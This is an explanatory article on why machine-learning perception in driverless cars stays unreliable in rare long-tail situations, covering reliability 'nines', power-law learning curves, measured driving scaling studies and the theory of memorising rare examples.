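# Why machine-learning perception stays unreliable in rare situations, and what reduces the errors

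## What does it mean for a perception system to be reliable?

A perception system is software that turns sensor data into a description of what is present. In a driverless car, the data come from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The description is usually a list of objects, which the software updates several times a second. Each object has a class such as "pedestrian" or "lorry", a position, a size, a speed and a confidence score. In medical imaging, the data are scans, and the description may be an outline around a suspected tumour. Other software, or a doctor, then acts on the description. A car brakes for a pedestrian on the list and drives on if the list is empty, so a perception error causes a driving error unless a later step catches it.

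A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the system fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported object that isn't there. In a 2018 talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, showed false alarms on a lane marking, a missed bicyclist, and a missed person next to a light pole. Developers can trade one error for the other by changing the confidence score at which the software reports an object. With a lower score, it misses fewer people but raises more false alarms. A car that brakes hard for lane markings is also a hazard, so a reliable system needs both error rates to be low at once.

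### Average loss and the long tail

Perception systems of this kind learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network so as to reduce the loss, a quantity that grows as the output departs from the label. Standard training minimises the average loss over all n examples:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n) / n

Overall accuracy counts every example equally, so a situation affects it in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose one situation makes up one example in 100,000 and the system gets it wrong every time. Fixing that failure completely would raise overall accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. Improving from 99.00% to 99.01% on a situation that makes up half the data would raise overall accuracy by five times as much.

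*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcycle rider who has fallen and lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. If such scenes have a small probability p, even total failure on them adds only an amount of order p to the average loss, so correcting the failure would barely reduce the loss that training minimizes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and their post promotes the company's tool for finding such cases, but this calculation does not depend on the tool.

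The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system encounters, which is why neglecting them matters. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman compares it to a lottery in which the rare outcome is a severe crash instead of a grand prize. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so someone who studied the results of a million tickets would probably have no record of the most important outcome.

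Many rare situations involve only common objects. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on how they are combined. If a person is resting a hand on the post of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop as usual and may then go. But the car should wait when a construction worker is holding a portable stop sign, until the worker turns the sign around. Common objects can combine in far more ways than anyone can collect examples of, which is a large part of why there are so many rare situations.

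How much road testing helps depends on how many kinds of rare situations there are. In the 2018 talk, Koopman assumed that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and that its developers test it for a billion miles. He then varied only the number of kinds of surprise.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
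| Kinds that turn up in a billion test miles | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises once engineers have fixed what turned up | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

Before testing, the average rate of surprises is the same in both columns, so you can't tell from it that a billion miles of work will eliminate nearly all surprises in one case and almost none in the other. Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and he put a question mark beside the claim that real roads have such a heavy tail. But researchers still treat the tail as an open problem. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) call generalisation to rare scenarios "a fundamental challenge" in self-driving.

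Test data, like training data, consists mostly of common situations. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, released a dataset of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, which its researchers selected for rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (2025) explains that existing benchmarks for this kind of driving software consist mainly of ordinary scenes. A high average score on such a benchmark therefore mostly reflects performance in common cases. The average also gives all errors of the same type equal weight, whether the software missed a distant parked van or a child in the road. Judging safety requires considering both how often an error occurs and how much harm it does.

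### How many nines?

Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that is right 90% of the time has one nine, a system that is right 99% of the time has two, and each further nine cuts the error rate to a tenth.

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, used this scale to explain why self-driving cars had lagged behind other uses of machine learning. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles, and she assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines. The best models on MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits, reached about 99.9%, and the research group Redwood Research had got a text generator to 99.997%. By her estimate, human drivers were about five orders of magnitude more reliable than what she regarded as a very good deep-learning model. She argued that benchmarks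 measure a model's average performance, while a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance.

Official statistics support Vance's death rate. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.34 in the year Vance wrote. Nobody has measured the figure of 100 decisions per mile. At 60 miles an hour, it means one decision every 0.6 seconds, which is plausible for small corrections of steering and speed but far too frequent for life-or-death choices. The answer would be nine nines at ten decisions per mile and eleven nines at a thousand. Vance offered the result as a rough estimate and expected people to dispute the details.

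One commenter objected that most of a driver's decisions "can easily be corrected, if wrong, by another decision." If a death requires two wrong decisions in a row, and the two errors are independent, then an error rate of one in 100,000 decisions leads to one death in 10 billion, because 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000. Under those assumptions, the driver needs five nines of reliability per decision (99.999%) instead of the ten that Vance calculated.

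Another commenter doubted that people are especially good at perception. Given less than a second to look, they may well classify images worse than a neural network does. On this view, people's strength is acting cautiously when a scene puzzles them. For example, Koopman was driving when he saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He felt that something was off and slowed down instead of driving between them. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. Software could also slow down or ask for help if it could detect its own uncertainty, but Koopman considers that problem far from solved.

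Vance's ten nines are based on a death rate that includes drunk, tired and texting drivers. An attentive driver does better, and some readers thought machines should have to match that driver. Others answered that the right comparison is the average driver if machines replace everybody, or the average taxi driver if they replace taxis. Several wanted to credit some of the nines to the engineers who designed the roads and the cars.

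The objections don't change the death rate per mile, but they undermine the inference from it to a rate per decision. The ten-nines figure applies to drivers, vehicles and roads working together, with many chances to recover from an error. A perception system can make far more than one error in 10 billion outputs and still be part of a safe car, as long as the rest of the system can recover from those errors.

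Driverless cars are also more widely used than in 2022, when Vance wrote that Google's project was still not in use on a large scale. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Assuming 100 decisions per mile, that is one injury crash in about 150 million decisions for Waymo and one in about 27 million for people. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, but this is only about three quarters of a nine, since a full nine is a tenfold reduction.

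These figures come from the company itself, which has a commercial interest in them. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also cites a study by the US insurers' research institute, IIHS, which covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, though the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison, and Waymo cannot yet isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. So nobody can yet say how many nines of reliability a driverless car has when measured by deaths, the outcome that Vance started from.

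Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described the effort behind such figures as "a march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy had a faultless ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the product was close. He guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

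This is one engineer's recollection, and he said he was unsure of the count, but it explains how progress can look fast and then slow while the team works at a steady pace. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine errors in every hundred attempts, which any passenger would notice. The same work later takes the system from 99.99% to 99.999%, which removes only nine errors in every hundred thousand. If the work consists of collecting more data, each step may take more work than the last, because error tends to fall very slowly as data grows. Patel suggested that newer general-purpose models now provide, without extra work, much of the basic scene understanding that early self-driving teams had to build. Karpathy was unsure how much they provide that way.

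### Chance errors and reproducible failures

The calculation for two wrong decisions in a row was valid only because the errors were independent. How far we can trust a perception system's average accuracy depends on whether its errors are also independent.

If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of camera frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses the same pedestrian in three consecutive frames is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A car that brakes as soon as the detector finds a person in any one of three frames will almost always brake, and the extra frames take a fraction of a second.

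A second detector finds 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every frame but always misses the hundredth, because its training data lacked pedestrians of that kind. If all pedestrians stay in view equally long, its accuracy per frame is also 99%. But checking more frames doesn't help it find the missing pedestrian, so it still fails on one pedestrian in 100. The car therefore fails to brake ten thousand times as often with this detector as with the first, although their average accuracy is identical.

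Some misses are random, but a reproducible failure recurs whenever the same kind of situation does. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Looking again at a road worker in a yellow jacket does not help such a system, because the jacket is still yellow in the next frame. Another car with the same software would have the same blind spot, whereas human drivers do not all share the same one.

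Real detectors mix the two kinds of error. Let q be the share of pedestrians whom the detector misses in every frame, and let it miss each of the others in 1% of frames, independently. After k frames the chance of having missed a given pedestrian is

q + (1 − q) × 0.01^k

With q at one in 10,000, the chance is about 1.01% after one frame, 0.02% after two and 0.0101% after three. After that it barely falls, because it cannot drop below q. More frames quickly eliminate most chance errors but not the reproducible failures, which therefore account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

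Treating misses as independent from frame to frame is a simplification. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same light against the same background, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. The missed person beside the light pole in Koopman's talk is an intermediate case, because the failure may last as long as the person stands there and end when they step away.

Because of this difference, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua regard a long mean time between failures, the usual engineering measure of reliability, as necessary but insufficient. Their test for a reproducible failure is to collect many variations of the scene and see whether the system does markedly worse on them than on average. The fallen motorcyclist meets this test, unlike a failure on a single odd frame. Koopman makes a related complaint that published crash statistics can serve as public relations that play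 down such cases, as reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle a single type of situation, freeway construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). It did so although its averages gave no cause for alarm. Its injury-crash rate in Phoenix to the end of 2025 was 0.58 per million miles, compared with 1.98 for human drivers, and federal data listed no Waymo incident in Phoenix connected with freeway construction.

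## Why does error fall so slowly once the common cases are learned?

Most examples in a driving dataset show ordinary traffic, which a network can learn from a small fraction of them. After that, most of its errors occur in situations that are rare in the data. Collecting more data reduces these errors slowly, because most of the new examples also show ordinary traffic. A learning curve, which plots error against the amount of training data, therefore drops steeply at first and then flattens.

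Measured learning curves often follow a power law:

error ≈ C × n^(−a)

Here n is the number of training examples, C is a constant, and a is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply the error falls. To cut the error to a tenth, a developer needs 10^(1/a) times as much data. That is ten times as much if a is 1, a hundred times if a is 0.5, and ten billion times if a is 0.1. If a system's error must still fall by several factors of ten, a small difference in the exponent can determine whether collecting more data is realistic.

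### A learner that only remembers

Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI had found that error on images, video and text falls as a power law, typically with an exponent below one half. Standard theory for a model with a fixed number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) predicts an exponent of one half or one, so it could not explain these results. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest model that could produce such power laws.

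Hutter's learner stores every situation it has seen, together with the right answer. It is always correct when a stored situation comes up again and always wrong when a situation is new. Let p_i be the probability of situation i. The learner errs on situation i if none of the n training examples showed it, which has probability (1 − p_i)^n, and it then comes up, which has probability p_i. Adding up all the situations gives

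error = p_1(1 − p_1)^n + p_2(1 − p_2)^n + p_3(1 − p_3)^n + …

We number the situations from the most common to the rarest and assume that the probability of the i-th, p_i, is proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1. This is a Zipf distribution, which word frequencies roughly follow. A smaller b gives a heavier tail, meaning that rare situations make up more of the total.

The scaling exponent follows from a short calculation:

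- The learner has almost certainly seen a situation whose probability is well above 1/n, and has probably missed one whose probability is well below it. The boundary lies near p_i = 1/n.
- Because p_i is proportional to i^(−b), the situation at the boundary has a rank k of about n^(1/b).
- The remaining error is roughly the combined probability of all situations rarer than that one. Summing i^(−b) from k onwards gives a total proportional to k^(1−b).
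- Putting n^(1/b) in place of k gives an error proportional to n^(−(b−1)/b).

For b = 2, the exponent is 1/2. If the probabilities add up to one, the error is about 0.69/√n, so the learner needs roughly 4,800 examples to reach 1% error and 480,000 to reach 0.1%. For b = 1.25, the exponent is 0.2 and the error is about 1.08/n^0.2. Reaching 1% takes about 15 billion examples, and reaching 0.1% takes 100,000 times as many.

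Error falls slowly because situations occur at every level of rarity. Whenever the learner has learned those that occur about once in n examples, others that are ten times rarer still cause much of its remaining error. Rarity alone would not have this effect. If there were m equally likely situations, the error after n examples would be about e^(−n/m), which falls much faster than any power law once n exceeds m.

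Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believes it captures a true reason for the measured curves. Its main weakness is that the learner cannot generalise, whereas a real network often handles a new situation because it has seen similar ones.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained driving networks on 21 of 23 kinds of traffic situation. One of the two kinds they held back was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. A network trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse at this than in similar situations from its training data. The gap narrowed quickly as the training data grew to 2 million demonstrations, apparently because the network had learned highway driving and passing obstacles separately and could combine them.

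In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained models only on the paths of other road users, then had them predict the path of Waymo's own car. The models did this reasonably well, and their error followed a similar trend as training grew, but they needed three to five times as many miles to reach the same error as models that had also seen the car's own paths. In this case, generalisation saved data without visibly changing how fast error fell.

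*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends Hutter's question to examples built from several levels of rules, where the error curve can be S-shaped. The error stays high until the learner detects the first level of rules, and the rest of the structure then becomes easier to recover. Road scenes have some of this structure, because familiar objects recur in new combinations. Hutter's list of unrelated situations is therefore a pessimistic model of them.

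### Finding and fixing surprises in road tests

The same formula applies to road testing, with surprises in place of training examples. Koopman's car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles, so a billion test miles would include about 1,000 surprises. That would be enough to cover all of 100 kinds of surprise, but only about 1% of 100,000 kinds.

Koopman made all kinds equally common within each example. Hutter's formula also covers mixtures of more common and less common surprises:

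| Kinds of surprise | Miles per surprise after a billion test miles and fixes | Test miles needed to reach 10 million miles per surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 100, equally common | over 20 billion | 230 million |
| Power law, b = 2 | about 46 million | about 50 million |
| Power law, b = 1.25 | about 3.7 million | about 150 billion |
| 100,000, equally common | 1.01 million | 230 billion |

With b = 2, testing reduces errors quickly at first, because a few common kinds of surprise cause most of them. The first tenfold improvement takes about 50 million miles, less than it would with 100 equally common kinds of surprise. The next takes nearly 5 billion miles. A development team could therefore see rapid early progress and still face a very long tail of rare surprises.

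All these figures are optimistic because they assume that every fix works and that neither the fixes nor changes in traffic create new surprises. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

### Noise from the common cases

Hutter's learner needs to see a situation only once, but a neural network learns through many small adjustments. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that this makes rare situations far harder to learn. They discuss end-to-end driving, in which a single network learns to go from sensor data to the car's path by imitating human drivers. Their employer, Mobileye, also has a commercial interest, since their post ends by pointing readers to the company's tool.

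One explanation is that at many moments a driver could safely do several things, such as merge now or wait, but the recording contains only what one driver did. If the network has learned that drivers merge half the time, it cannot predict any better, yet every new recording still differs from its prediction. Training therefore keeps pushing the network's weights towards whatever the latest driver did.

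Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua model this with a small artificial problem. Nine in ten examples belong to a single common type, and a coin toss decides the label of each. The rest belong to many rare types, whose probabilities follow a power law with exponent b. All examples of a given rare type share the same label. Each rare type has its own direction in the d-dimensional input space, and the network must learn the right weight along that direction to label the type correctly.

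The network trains by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. At each step, training takes one example and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that example. After T steps, two influences have acted on the weight that matters for a rare type of probability p:

- The rare type has come up about pT times and has pushed the weight the same way each time. This signal has a size of about pT.
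- The common examples have pushed the weight at random, because their labels are random. Each push spreads over d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of it falls along this one direction. Random pushes partly cancel, so the total grows with √T instead of T. This noise has a size of about √(T/d).

The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the rare type reliably only once the signal-to-noise ratio reaches about one, which takes roughly 1/(d p²) steps. Smaller training steps do not help, because they shrink the signal and the noise alike.

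If a situation makes up one example in a million and d is 1,000, Hutter's learner needs about a million examples before it is likely to have seen the situation. By the noise argument, the network needs a billion, by which time the situation has come up about 1,000 times. The rarer the situation, the more times the network needs to see it. For situations more common than one in d, the noise is no obstacle, because the network passes the threshold by the time it has seen the situation once.

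The rest of the derivation follows Hutter's. The network has now learned the cases with probability p above 1/√(Td), which are about the (Td)^(1/(2b)) most common ones. The combined probability of all rarer cases falls as T^(−(b−1)/(2b)), so the exponent is half of Hutter's.

| b | Exponent for a learner that only remembers | Data for a tenfold cut in error | Exponent with noise from common cases | Data for a tenfold cut in error |
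|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 times | 0.25 | 10,000 times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 10^5 times | 0.1 | 10^10 times |

When error falls as a power of the amount of training data, halving the exponent squares the factor by which the data must grow to achieve the same reduction in error. If real networks learn this way, no fleet of cars could collect enough data to reach very low error on a heavy tail of rare situations just by driving more.

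### Does the noise argument hold for real networks?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say this slow rate matches what researchers measure in practice. They attribute an exponent below 0.1 to the Chinchilla study of language models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size. An exponent just under 0.1 is closer to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

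The two studies differ partly because Hoffmann and colleagues included a constant for the loss that no amount of data can remove and fitted the exponent to the rest, whereas Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss. The artificial problem counts only errors that learning can remove, so 0.28 is the fairer comparison. At that exponent, cutting the removable error a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a figure of 10^20 times for an exponent of 0.1.

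Even a close match would be weak evidence, because b is free to vary. In the companion post that introduces Mobileye's tool, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that b = 1.25 gives exactly 0.1. Hutter's formula also gives 0.1, without any noise, if b is 1.11. We could distinguish the two explanations only by measuring b for real road situations, and neither post contains such a measurement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe b = 2 as a moderate tail like that of natural language, whereas Hutter puts word frequencies close to b = 1.

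The artificial problem itself raises a further difficulty. The network has a layer of hidden units, each of which responds to some inputs and outputs zero for the others. In the ideal solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give, each unit that handles rare types outputs zero on the common examples. A unit that outputs zero for an input receives no gradient from it, so that input doesn't change the unit's incoming weights. Once the network has reached this arrangement, the coin-toss labels can no longer disturb what it has learned about the rare types.

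If the noise stops accumulating after some fixed number of steps T₀, it stays at about √(T₀/d) while the signal keeps growing as pT. The network then needs √(T₀/d)/p steps for the signal to catch up, or about 1/p steps if that is more. Either way, the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/p instead of 1/p², which restores Hutter's exponent.

The noise argument may still describe early training, before the units have specialised, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no simulation showing how long that period lasts. In a large network, many units probably respond to both common and rare inputs, and the noise would still affect those units. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that the effect compounds from layer to layer and makes deep networks worse than their formula predicts. The effect could equally be weaker in deep networks that separate rare inputs from common ones, and only experiments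 can settle the question.

The slowdown in their problem comes from training shared weights step by step, and a different way of training could in principle avoid it. They also describe it as an information-theoretic limit, which would mean that no learner could do better with the same data. That claim is too strong, because the rare labels in their problem are never wrong, so Hutter's learner would get each rare type right after seeing it once. Hutter also analysed the case where labels are noisy in every situation. For his learner, with squared error as the loss, noise adds a constant that more data cannot remove and a term that shrinks either about as fast as 1/n or in step with the main curve. The exponent (b−1)/b does not change. His learner keeps a separate record for each situation, so noise in one cannot affect another.

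### Measured learning curves

Most recent large studies of learning curves in driving measure path prediction rather than object detection, so they test the theory for perception only indirectly. They come largely from companies that sell or use the technology.

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models to predict, from the output of a perception system, where the car and other road users will go over the next 11 seconds. The data came from 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models had between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters and were trained with varying amounts of computation. The loss on new data fell roughly as a power law in computation, but the curve bent upwards slightly, and a power law plus a constant fit it much better.

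For a given amount of computation, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because driving straight ahead dominates the data, so a model needs a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. This hypothesis would fit the long-tail explanation, but they give no separate curve for rare situations.

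Baniodeh and colleagues also let the models drive in simulation, on scenes chosen to be interesting and diverse, and counted collisions and cases where the car made much more or much less progress than a human driver. These failures decreased as training grew, but they warn that the range of training they tested is too narrow to establish a power law for this measure. They mention a smaller 2025 study in which Yao and colleagues also enlarged a perception model and found that errors fell with scale, but that the largest models overfitted, fitting their training data at the expense of new data.

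*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) plots error against the amount of training data for each type of manoeuvre. The researchers, mainly at Nvidia, which makes chips and develops driving software, trained networks to predict a car's path over the next three seconds directly from a camera image. The datasets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the one before. Error is the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

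| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m |

The last doubling of the data cut the error by about 2.5% for lane keeping and lane changes and by 3.5% for turns. Lane changes and turns, the two less common manoeuvres, still have nearly twice the error of lane keeping. They are also harder, so the table does not isolate the effect of rarity. Even a manoeuvre that makes up 3% of the data is much more common than a fallen motorcyclist.

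Naumann and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that cutting the overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, a 3% cut about 29,000 and a 5% cut about 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because the curves they fitted to smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

The networks also drove a simulated car on two highway routes. The distance they covered before leaving the road stopped improving at around one kilometre, which they reached with 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute this to a known weakness of learning by imitation. A small steering error takes the car into positions that careful human drivers never recorded, so the network has not learned how to recover. The network's own errors create these rare cases, and recording more good driving adds few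 examples of them.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports an error curve that flattens more abruptly. A driving model with half a billion parameters had an average path error of 1.016 m after training on 100,000 video segments, 0.880 m with 500,000 and 0.874 m with 2 million. Increasing the data fivefold cut the error by 13%, but a further fourfold increase cut it by less than 1%. However, the model trained for the same number of steps each time, so it saw each example fewer times when the dataset was larger. Longer training on the larger datasets might have reduced the error further.

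Average loss can be very predictable, but performance in a rare case is much harder to predict. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), researchers trained more than 200 models to generate driving videos, which is not a perception task. A power law fitted to these models predicted the loss of one eight times larger to within 3.6%. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the curves for most manoeuvres followed power laws closely, but the results for reversing varied widely from run to run because cars so seldom reverse. The model had no collisions while reversing once it had trained on 5,000 scenes, but with so few cases this is weak evidence that it had learned to reverse safely.

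An older study by Zheng and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, provides the clearest measurement on uncommon situations. They trained networks on between 10,000 and 4 million driving demonstrations, with the largest set totaling over 30,000 hours. Overall path error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188. Performance in simulated driving did not follow a power law, and the gains in safety slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

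Zheng and colleagues then added more examples of two kinds of situation that the network handled badly, while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. For lane changes connected with a side road, they raised the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836, and the error fell by a third, from 0.788 to 0.529. For joining a highway from a side road, they raised the number from 643 to 2,569, and the error fell from 0.786 to 0.593.

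These figures correspond to exponents of about 0.27 and 0.20 in the number of examples of each kind, compared with 0.188 for the overall error. The rare situations were no slower to learn than average once the network received examples of them, but those examples take a long time to turn up. Cutting the overall error by a third would take about eight times as much data of every kind, or 14 million more demonstrations. About 17,000 extra examples of the lane change were enough to cut its error by that much. This was a single experiment on two kinds of situation, each with hundreds of examples at the start, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for situations that a whole fleet has recorded only once or twice.

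Richer training signals might also make each example more useful. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) examines how the error curves change when a driving model learns from the recordings themselves, through world modelling, as well as from the driver's actions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also recommend this kind of extra supervision, because the model then relies less on ambiguous examples of what one driver did.

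### Slow curves and true floors

A flat curve can mean that error is still falling slowly, or that it has nearly reached a floor, which is an error that no amount of data will remove. The usual formula with a floor is

error = floor + C × n^(−a)

Wrong labels put a floor under measured error. If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong, even a perfect system will appear to be wrong about 2% of the time. Ambiguous labels have a similar effect, because more examples don't remove the ambiguity, just as watching more coin tosses doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Error can also stop falling because information is missing, as when none of the sensors could detect a pedestrian, or because the network is too small to represent the patterns in the data.

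Including an error floor in the fit can greatly change the exponent. Naumann and colleagues scaled their errors so that the largest was 1, then fitted a floor of 0.543 and an exponent of 0.396. Their fitted curve falls from about 1.00 at 16 hours to 0.58 at 8,192 hours. A power law without a floor, drawn through those two points, would have an exponent of only 0.09. The same measurements can therefore be read as a very slow power law or as a fairly fast one approaching its floor.

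An exponent near 0.4 would also be hard to reconcile with the noise argument. That formula gives 0.4 only if b is 5, in which case the most common of the rare types would account for 96% of all rare examples, leaving little of a long tail. Hutter's formula gives 0.4 when b is 1.67. The comparison is loose, because a path error in metres is not a count of situations the network has yet to learn.

The choice of curve also affects what a developer should do next. Under a plain power law, more data always helps, even if the amount needed becomes impractical. Under the curve with a floor, no amount of data could cut the error at 8,192 hours by more than about 7%. But that limit applies only to one particular network. When Naumann and colleagues used a larger image-processing component, with 24 million parameters instead of 11 million, the network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of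 data. At least part of the flattening therefore came from the network's size rather than from the data or the roads.

Baniodeh and colleagues could not say what causes the constant, or floor, in their own curves. It may come from unpredictability, since nobody can be certain what another driver will do. They think the main causes are more likely to be in their setup: the dataset is limited in size, training examples overlap, and the models receive only a basic summary of each scene from the perception system. Developers can test such explanations one at a time by correcting labels, adding sensor information or enlarging the network, and a drop in the curve would show that the floor was not a property of the task.

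Rare situations contribute so little to the average error that irreducible error on ambiguous common cases can also hide progress on them. To see that progress, developers need to measure a separate error curve for each kind of rare situation, as Zheng and colleagues began to do, with enough test examples to distinguish improvement from chance.

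## Does learning general rules conflict with remembering exceptions?

Hutter's learner remembers every situation it has seen and generalises from none of them. Standard image networks typically fit 95% to 100% of their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, even when they get far fewer new images right. This differs from what machine-learning courses usually teach, which is that a good model finds general patterns and ignores the quirks of individual examples. To explain it, Feldman (2019) proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that if the data have a long tail, a learner that doesn't memorise its odd examples will also make more errors on new examples.

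### What counts as memorisation

Feldman's definition compares networks trained with a particular example to networks trained without it:

memorisation of an example = P(correct on it after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it)

The probabilities reflect the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. Suppose 95% of networks label a photograph of a fallen motorcyclist correctly when it is in their training data, but only 20% do when it is left out. Its memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. An ordinary photograph of a car scores close to zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other car photographs.

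The average of this score over a training set almost exactly equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A network that gets every training example right and 76% of new ones has an average score of about 0.24. That gap is also a common measure of overfitting, but Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn in *SoK*, a review of the field, against treating memorisation and overfitting as the same. Memorising certain examples can improve a network's performance on new data, whereas overfitting worsens it as training goes on.

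### What a learner loses by not memorising

Feldman assumes that each situation has one correct label, which the learner cannot always work out from other situations. The learner also doesn't know how common each situation is. The difficult examples are those that appear only once in the training data, because each could come from a situation that will recur fairly often or from a freak event.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two possible labels, which are equally likely and follow no pattern. Half of all cases come from 500 uncommon situations and the other half from 500,000 extremely rare ones.

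| | Uncommon situations | Freak situations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of situations | 500 | 500,000 |
| Probability of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Number that appear exactly once in training | about 184 | about 500 |
| Share of future cases that these make up | 18.4% | 0.05% |

A learner that remembers everything still has to guess in situations it has never seen, which gives it an error of 34.2%, the lowest possible here. A more cautious learner that ignored anything it had seen only once would also have to guess in the situations in the last row, and its error would rise by 9.2 percentage points to 43.4%.

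Nearly all the benefit of remembering the once-seen examples comes from the 184 uncommon situations. If the learner could identify the 500 freak ones, it could ignore them and lose only 0.025 points. But all 684 have appeared exactly once, so it can't tell them apart and has to remember them all to keep the useful 184.

Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation. For any learner,

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × M

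Here M is the expected number of once-seen training examples that the learner still gets wrong after training. The factor τ is the average probability of a situation that has appeared exactly once among n examples:

τ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

E is an average over a situation's possible probabilities p. In the example, τ is about 0.00027, or one in 3,700. A learner that guesses on all 684 once-seen examples gets about 342 of them wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 again gives the 9.2 points. The full theorem adds similar terms for examples seen twice, three times and so on.

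Feldman also calculated the added error for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 situations, 50,000 training examples and ten labels. About 17% of the training examples appear only once. The best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that cannot fit the examples that appear once has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

Failing to memorise rare examples adds a lot of error only if situations with a probability near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, make up a substantial share of the total. If every situation were either much more common or much rarer than that, the learner would see the common ones many times and could safely ignore the rest. A long tail always has some situations near 1/n, so collecting more data changes which examples the learner must memorise but doesn't remove the need to memorise.

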